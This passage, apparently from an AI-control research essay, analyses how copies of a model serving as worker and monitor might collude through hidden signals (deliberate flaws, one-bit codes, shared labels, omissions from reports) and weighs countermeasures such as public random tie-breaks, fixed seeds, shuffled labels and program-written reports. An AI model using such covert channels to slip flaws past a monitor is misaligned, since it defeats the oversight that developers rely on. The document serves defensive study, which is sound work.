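Airlines have an obvious reason to want higher fares, whereas there is little evidence that current models are inclined to collude. The airlines had also dealt with each other for years and could postpone a date for weeks while they bargained. A copy of a model that monitors another copy's work by reading one report, and keeps no memory of it, can't make a counterproposal or punish the worker next time. Such copies therefore can't do much of what the airlines allegedly did, unless the developer gives them memory or lets them exchange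 several messages about the same piece of work.

In other respects, copies may find collusion easier. The airlines had to bargain because each preferred higher fares on different routes. Two copies whose training gave them the same aim may have nothing to bargain about, and the worker might need to convey only whether a flaw is deliberate. Because the copies share weights, they may also arrive at the same signaling code without a public list of market numbers.

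Copies of a model may also be able to send the remaining signals without the risks that firms faced. T-Mobile could have ended up with an unwanted licence in Missouri, and an airline that raises its fares on Friday can lose a weekend's sales. A worker that chooses between two equally good plans loses nothing either way. Leaving such choices open is therefore likely to be more dangerous with models than it was with bidders and airlines.

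Developers can test a change of format more directly than regulators could. Bajari and Yeo had to compare auctions held years apart, and Miller had to compare different parts of the airline market. A developer can give the same model the same code under two templates, thousands of times, and measure how often the monitor lets a known flaw through.

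## Taking the choice away from the model: tie-break rules and shuffled labels

A company has more control over its own models than the FCC had over bidders. It can use a template to define which reports are acceptable, and a program that the worker can't influence to select which of them the monitor reads.

### Breaking ties with a public random number

Suppose again that the "untested cases" field has room for only one entry, and that "currencies without cents" and "refunds of zero" are equally fair. If the worker chooses, the field can carry 1 bit. Under a tie-break rule, a program chooses instead, for example by taking the first entry if a random number is even and the second if it is odd. The entry then depends only on the number and the two options, so the monitor can't learn anything from it about the worker's intentions. The field's capacity falls to zero, even if the copies agree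 on a code.

A fixed rule, such as taking the alphabetically first entry, would also remove the choice. But the engineer would then never read about refunds of zero, and the worker could predict the outcome and try to change it by adding or removing options.

The random number should be public so that anyone can check that the program followed the rule. NIST, the US standards agency, provides a public source of random numbers for similar reasons. It should keep auditors from biasing a selection and keep the people they audit from knowing it in advance. Brandão (2021), in *Randomness Beacon Applications*, adds that a public audit needs a precise, fixed procedure for turning the number into a decision. Internet engineers already select committee members this way, using the method in Eastlake's *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (2004).

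The number must stay the same if the worker resubmits its report. Otherwise, a worker that saw an unfavourable number could break the template on purpose to get a new one. Verma's experiments allowed up to four attempts, which would give the worker the entry it wanted 15 times in 16 when there were two entries. Tailor prevents such retries by tying each number to a fixed public schedule and to the record of earlier messages.

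The worker should not write the list of options either. If it lists only "refunds of zero", the program has to pick that entry, and the field carries a full bit again. If the monitor saw the whole list, the list could carry log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, because two entries allow three lists (either one alone, or both).

Random selection also helps little when the worker writes every option. A worker asked for eight versions of the corrected code could put the same odd variable name in all of them, and the signal would get through whichever version the program picked. To prevent this, the versions would have to come from unrelated models, which would multiply the cost.

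### Fixing the seed

Free text has too many acceptable versions to list, but a language model already chooses among them partly at random. A program draws each token according to the model's probabilities, using random numbers that are all derived from one starting number, called the seed.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses the seed to catch a tampered server that hides stolen model weights in ordinary answers. A separate machine runs the model again with the same seed and checks whether the seed would plausibly have produced each token. The match is not always exact, because small differences in computer arithmetic can change a token. Even so, the check slowed the undetected theft of weights at least 200-fold on a model with 30 billion parameters.

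A fixed seed controls only the random sampling of words, so rerunning the model with the same seed does not detect signals that the model deliberately puts in the probabilities themselves. A colluding worker could give "fixed" a probability of 100% when a flaw is deliberate and "corrected" a probability of 100% when it is an honest mistake. The second run would produce the same word, confirming that nobody had tampered with the server but missing the signal.

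### Why changing the labels breaks a code

A company can also leave the choice with the worker but make it harder for the copies to agree on what the choice means. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains the principle with a game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn 1 point if they pull the same one. If they have no shared names for the levers, they can only pick at random, so they match 1 time in 10.

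Now suppose one lever pays only 0.9 points. If both players choose at random among the other nine, they earn 1/9, or 0.11 points, on average. The lever that pays less is the only one they can both identify, so they can both choose it and earn 0.9 points.

In Other-Play, a training method from Hu and colleagues, two agents play together, but each sees its own random relabelling of the game. A habit such as "pull the third lever" fails because one agent's third lever may be the other's seventh. Only strategies that work under every relabelling earn a reliable reward. They wanted agents that could cooperate with strangers, but a company could use the same relabelling to stop copies of a model from relying on private codes.

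Suppose the "untested cases" field has four permitted entries, all equally fair, and a program gives the worker and the monitor different lists:

| Entry | Worker's list | Monitor's list |
|---|---|---|
| currencies without cents | 1. Q | 3. N |
| refunds of zero | 2. X | 1. W |
| partial refunds | 3. R | 4. P |
| expired cards | 4. H | 2. J |

The worker enters a letter, and the program translates it into the monitor's letter for the same entry. If the worker marks a deliberate flaw by choosing the first item on its list, the monitor sees one of the four entries at random and can't tell that it was first on the worker's list. Shuffling defeats codes that depend on letters or positions, but the worker can still choose an entry for its meaning, so the capacity remains log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

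Each copy needs a separately shuffled list. Otherwise, "the first item" would still mean the same entry to both. Two copies that always chose the first of five items would match every time with a shared list, but only 1 time in 5 with separately shuffled ones.

The program should shuffle the options' labels as well as their order, because models can be biased towards certain labels and positions. GPT-oss-120B often chose the first option, but *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a bias towards the letter A that persisted when the order changed. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) kept such biases out of its results by drawing a pair of letters, such as J and F or Q and X, for each game and reordering the options in every round.

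### What survives a change of names

Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and give each other hints about colour or rank. Agents trained in the ordinary way averaged about 24 points out of 25 with their training partners but only 2.5 with agents from other training runs. One agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took that hint to mean "play your second". Shuffling the colours during training raised the average with unfamiliar partners to 15.3.

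Shuffling removed the codes that relied on particular colours, but other codes survived. One agent used a hint about any colour to tell its partner to play its fifth card. This still worked because a colour hint differs from a rank hint whatever the colours are called. Similarly, a blank field in the refund report differs from a filled one whatever names the program gives the entries.

Agents trained with shuffled colours also scored about as well with their own partners as agents trained without shuffling (23.93 points against 23.97). They had apparently found other ways to communicate. A worker and monitor trained together on shuffled templates might do the same, so a company that relies on shuffling should avoid training them together.

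Shuffling can't hide a natural order either. Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours but not the ranks, because players must play the cards in order of rank. Similarly, a program could rename the scores on a severity scale Q, X, R, H and Y, but the worker would still need to know which one stands for the most serious problem. A code such as "the highest score means deliberate" would therefore still work. A preference for the middle of the scale would also remain, and Aharon and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B favoured central options on the Nottingham questions.

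Copies may also rank the remaining options in the same way. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, showed that Other-Play can leave several equally good strategies that don't work together. Agents could still agree by scoring the strategies with a shared neural network and choosing the highest-scoring one. The network's random weights made the ranking arbitrary, but it worked because every agent used the same one. Copies of a model already share their weights, so they might not need to arrange such a ranking. But the ranking couldn't help them choose among options that differ only in name, such as the nine levers worth 1 point.

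Reference points can also come from outside the template. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) has agents coordinate on what they are both attending to, which works even when the options are otherwise interchangeable. The worker and the monitor both read the refund code, so a striking line in it could be a reference point for them.

### How well models agree on a code

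Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested whether language models can use such cues to agree on what a signal means. One player sees a cat or a dog and can turn a light on or leave it off. The other sees only the light and guesses the animal. They earn 10 points for a correct guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. The first player can also reveal the animal at a cost of 5, which leaves a safe 5 points. If *p* is the probability that they agree on the code, signalling pays only if

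10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 5, or *p* > 75%.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for the cat, so it could coordinate with another instance of itself. But when it played with GPT-5.2, its partner read "on" as the dog. Several other models turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so their partner learned nothing from it.

Telling the models that their partner was an identical instance made them do worse. GPT-5.2 revealed the animal about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on for either animal. It behaved as if the copies shared an obvious code when they did not. This is evidence that copies cannot always agree on a code, but Gemini's success shows that some can. More capable models were not reliably better or worse at the game, so a company would have to test its own models.

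The names in the game changed what the models did. GPT models revealed the animal more often when the signals were a red and a blue light instead of "on" and "off". Agents that wrote programs to play the game often relied on alphabetical order, in which "cat" comes before "dog". The order is reversed in German, where "Hund" comes before "Katze". In a similar game with the labels A, C, 1 and 2, separately written programs matched A with 1 and C with 2 and agreed almost perfectly. Shuffled, neutral names would disrupt codes like these.

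### A program that writes the report

With separate rendering, the worker supplies the content as field values and an ordinary program turns them into text, so the worker doesn't choose the wording. Schroeder de Witt describes a precedent in which a service's bill can leak a customer's data. To address this, the customer can write the bill, and the owner of the service can only accept or reject it.

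From the values in the refund template, a program could write:

> The worker corrected existing code in refunds.py. It added 4 tests, and all of them pass. It did not test currencies without cents.

The free-prose report could carry about 84 bits in its wording, while this text carries none beyond those in the values. Unlike a model that rewrites text, the program doesn't choose its wording or garble figures. It could also list the changed files and count the tests itself, so the worker would supply only the type of change and the untested cases.

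Rendering makes shuffling more practical, because the program can show the worker and the monitor differently ordered lists while the engineer always reads the same layout. Rendering doesn't stop the copies from agreeing on what a value means, though. The main drawback is that the program can write only the sentences its designer foresaw, so it couldn't explain what the rounding mistake was unless the template had a field for it.

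### A different format for each copy

A company could go further and give the worker and the monitor different data formats, languages or sets of fields. Models' habits depend partly on the format. For instance, their answers varied more with square brackets than in chat. Copies given different formats might therefore match less often, but nobody has tested whether this makes collusion harder.

Different formats also make reports harder to compare. In the earlier example, an auditor noticed 20 blank fields among 1,000 reports because an honest batch would have about 10. If those reports were split evenly among ten formats, each group of 100 would have about two blanks instead of one, and about a quarter of honest groups have two or more. The auditor would see the excess only after combining the groups.

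It is better to give every model the same fields and vary only their names, order and layout. A program can then translate every report into one format for the auditor and the engineer. If the fields themselves differed, some of the information wouldn't be comparable.

### The cost of choosing and checking

A tie-break rule requires someone to list the acceptable options and decide which are equally good. That is easy for the order of findings but hard for a research plan, where ten two-way choices already produce 1,024 plans. Wrongly treating plans as equal also lowers quality. If one plan has a 90% chance of working and another has 80%, picking between them at random gives an 85% chance, 5 points less than always picking the better one. A company could limit ties to plans with nearly equal scores, but it would have to keep the worker from scoring them, because the worker could exclude a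 plan by rating it slightly too low.

Tailor's system must also show that each message follows from the permitted input, the public random number and the rules. Its strictest mode produces a proof for every message, which takes a median of 27.5 seconds. A faster mode produces a proof for every sixth message, and the others take a median of 0.33 milliseconds. Both modes check every message's format and random number, which takes little time.

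Proving all 720 requests in OpenAI's illustrative snapshot would take about 5.5 hours, at 27.5 seconds each, if the system handled them one after another. Proving one in six would take about 55 minutes. But if the worker knows which messages will need a proof, it can break the rules in the others. Using a public random number to choose the messages would prevent this. A worker that broke the rules once would still go undetected five times in six, but one that broke them ten times would go undetected only about 16% of the time.

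Proving that a language model itself ran correctly takes far longer. Rinberg and colleagues report that such proofs take hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2. Even at 100 seconds per token, a proof for the 42-word refund report would take more than an hour. A company that runs the tie-break and rendering programs itself may not need proofs, as long as the worker can't alter the programs or their records.

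### Choices that stay with the model

A tie-break rule can close a channel completely. Shuffling labels leaves it open, and one bit can be enough for collusion if copies of the model agree on a code. Schroeder de Witt notes that methods for controlling what agents regard as obvious are far less developed than methods for controlling what they can access.

Closing some channels also encourages colluders to use others. Tailor had a search program look for ways to signal. Once the rules had fixed the formatting, the program switched to the choice between plans and the details of tool commands. The worker in the refund example could likewise signal through the code itself or the timing of its report.

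The worker also decides what to report. Suppose it finds that refunds of zero skip approval and doesn't mention this. A tie-break rule can't select an entry that isn't on the list, and a rendering program can't describe a problem that isn't in its input. A required field would force the worker to answer a question about approvals, but it could answer falsely. The company would then need an independent test of the code to find the problem.
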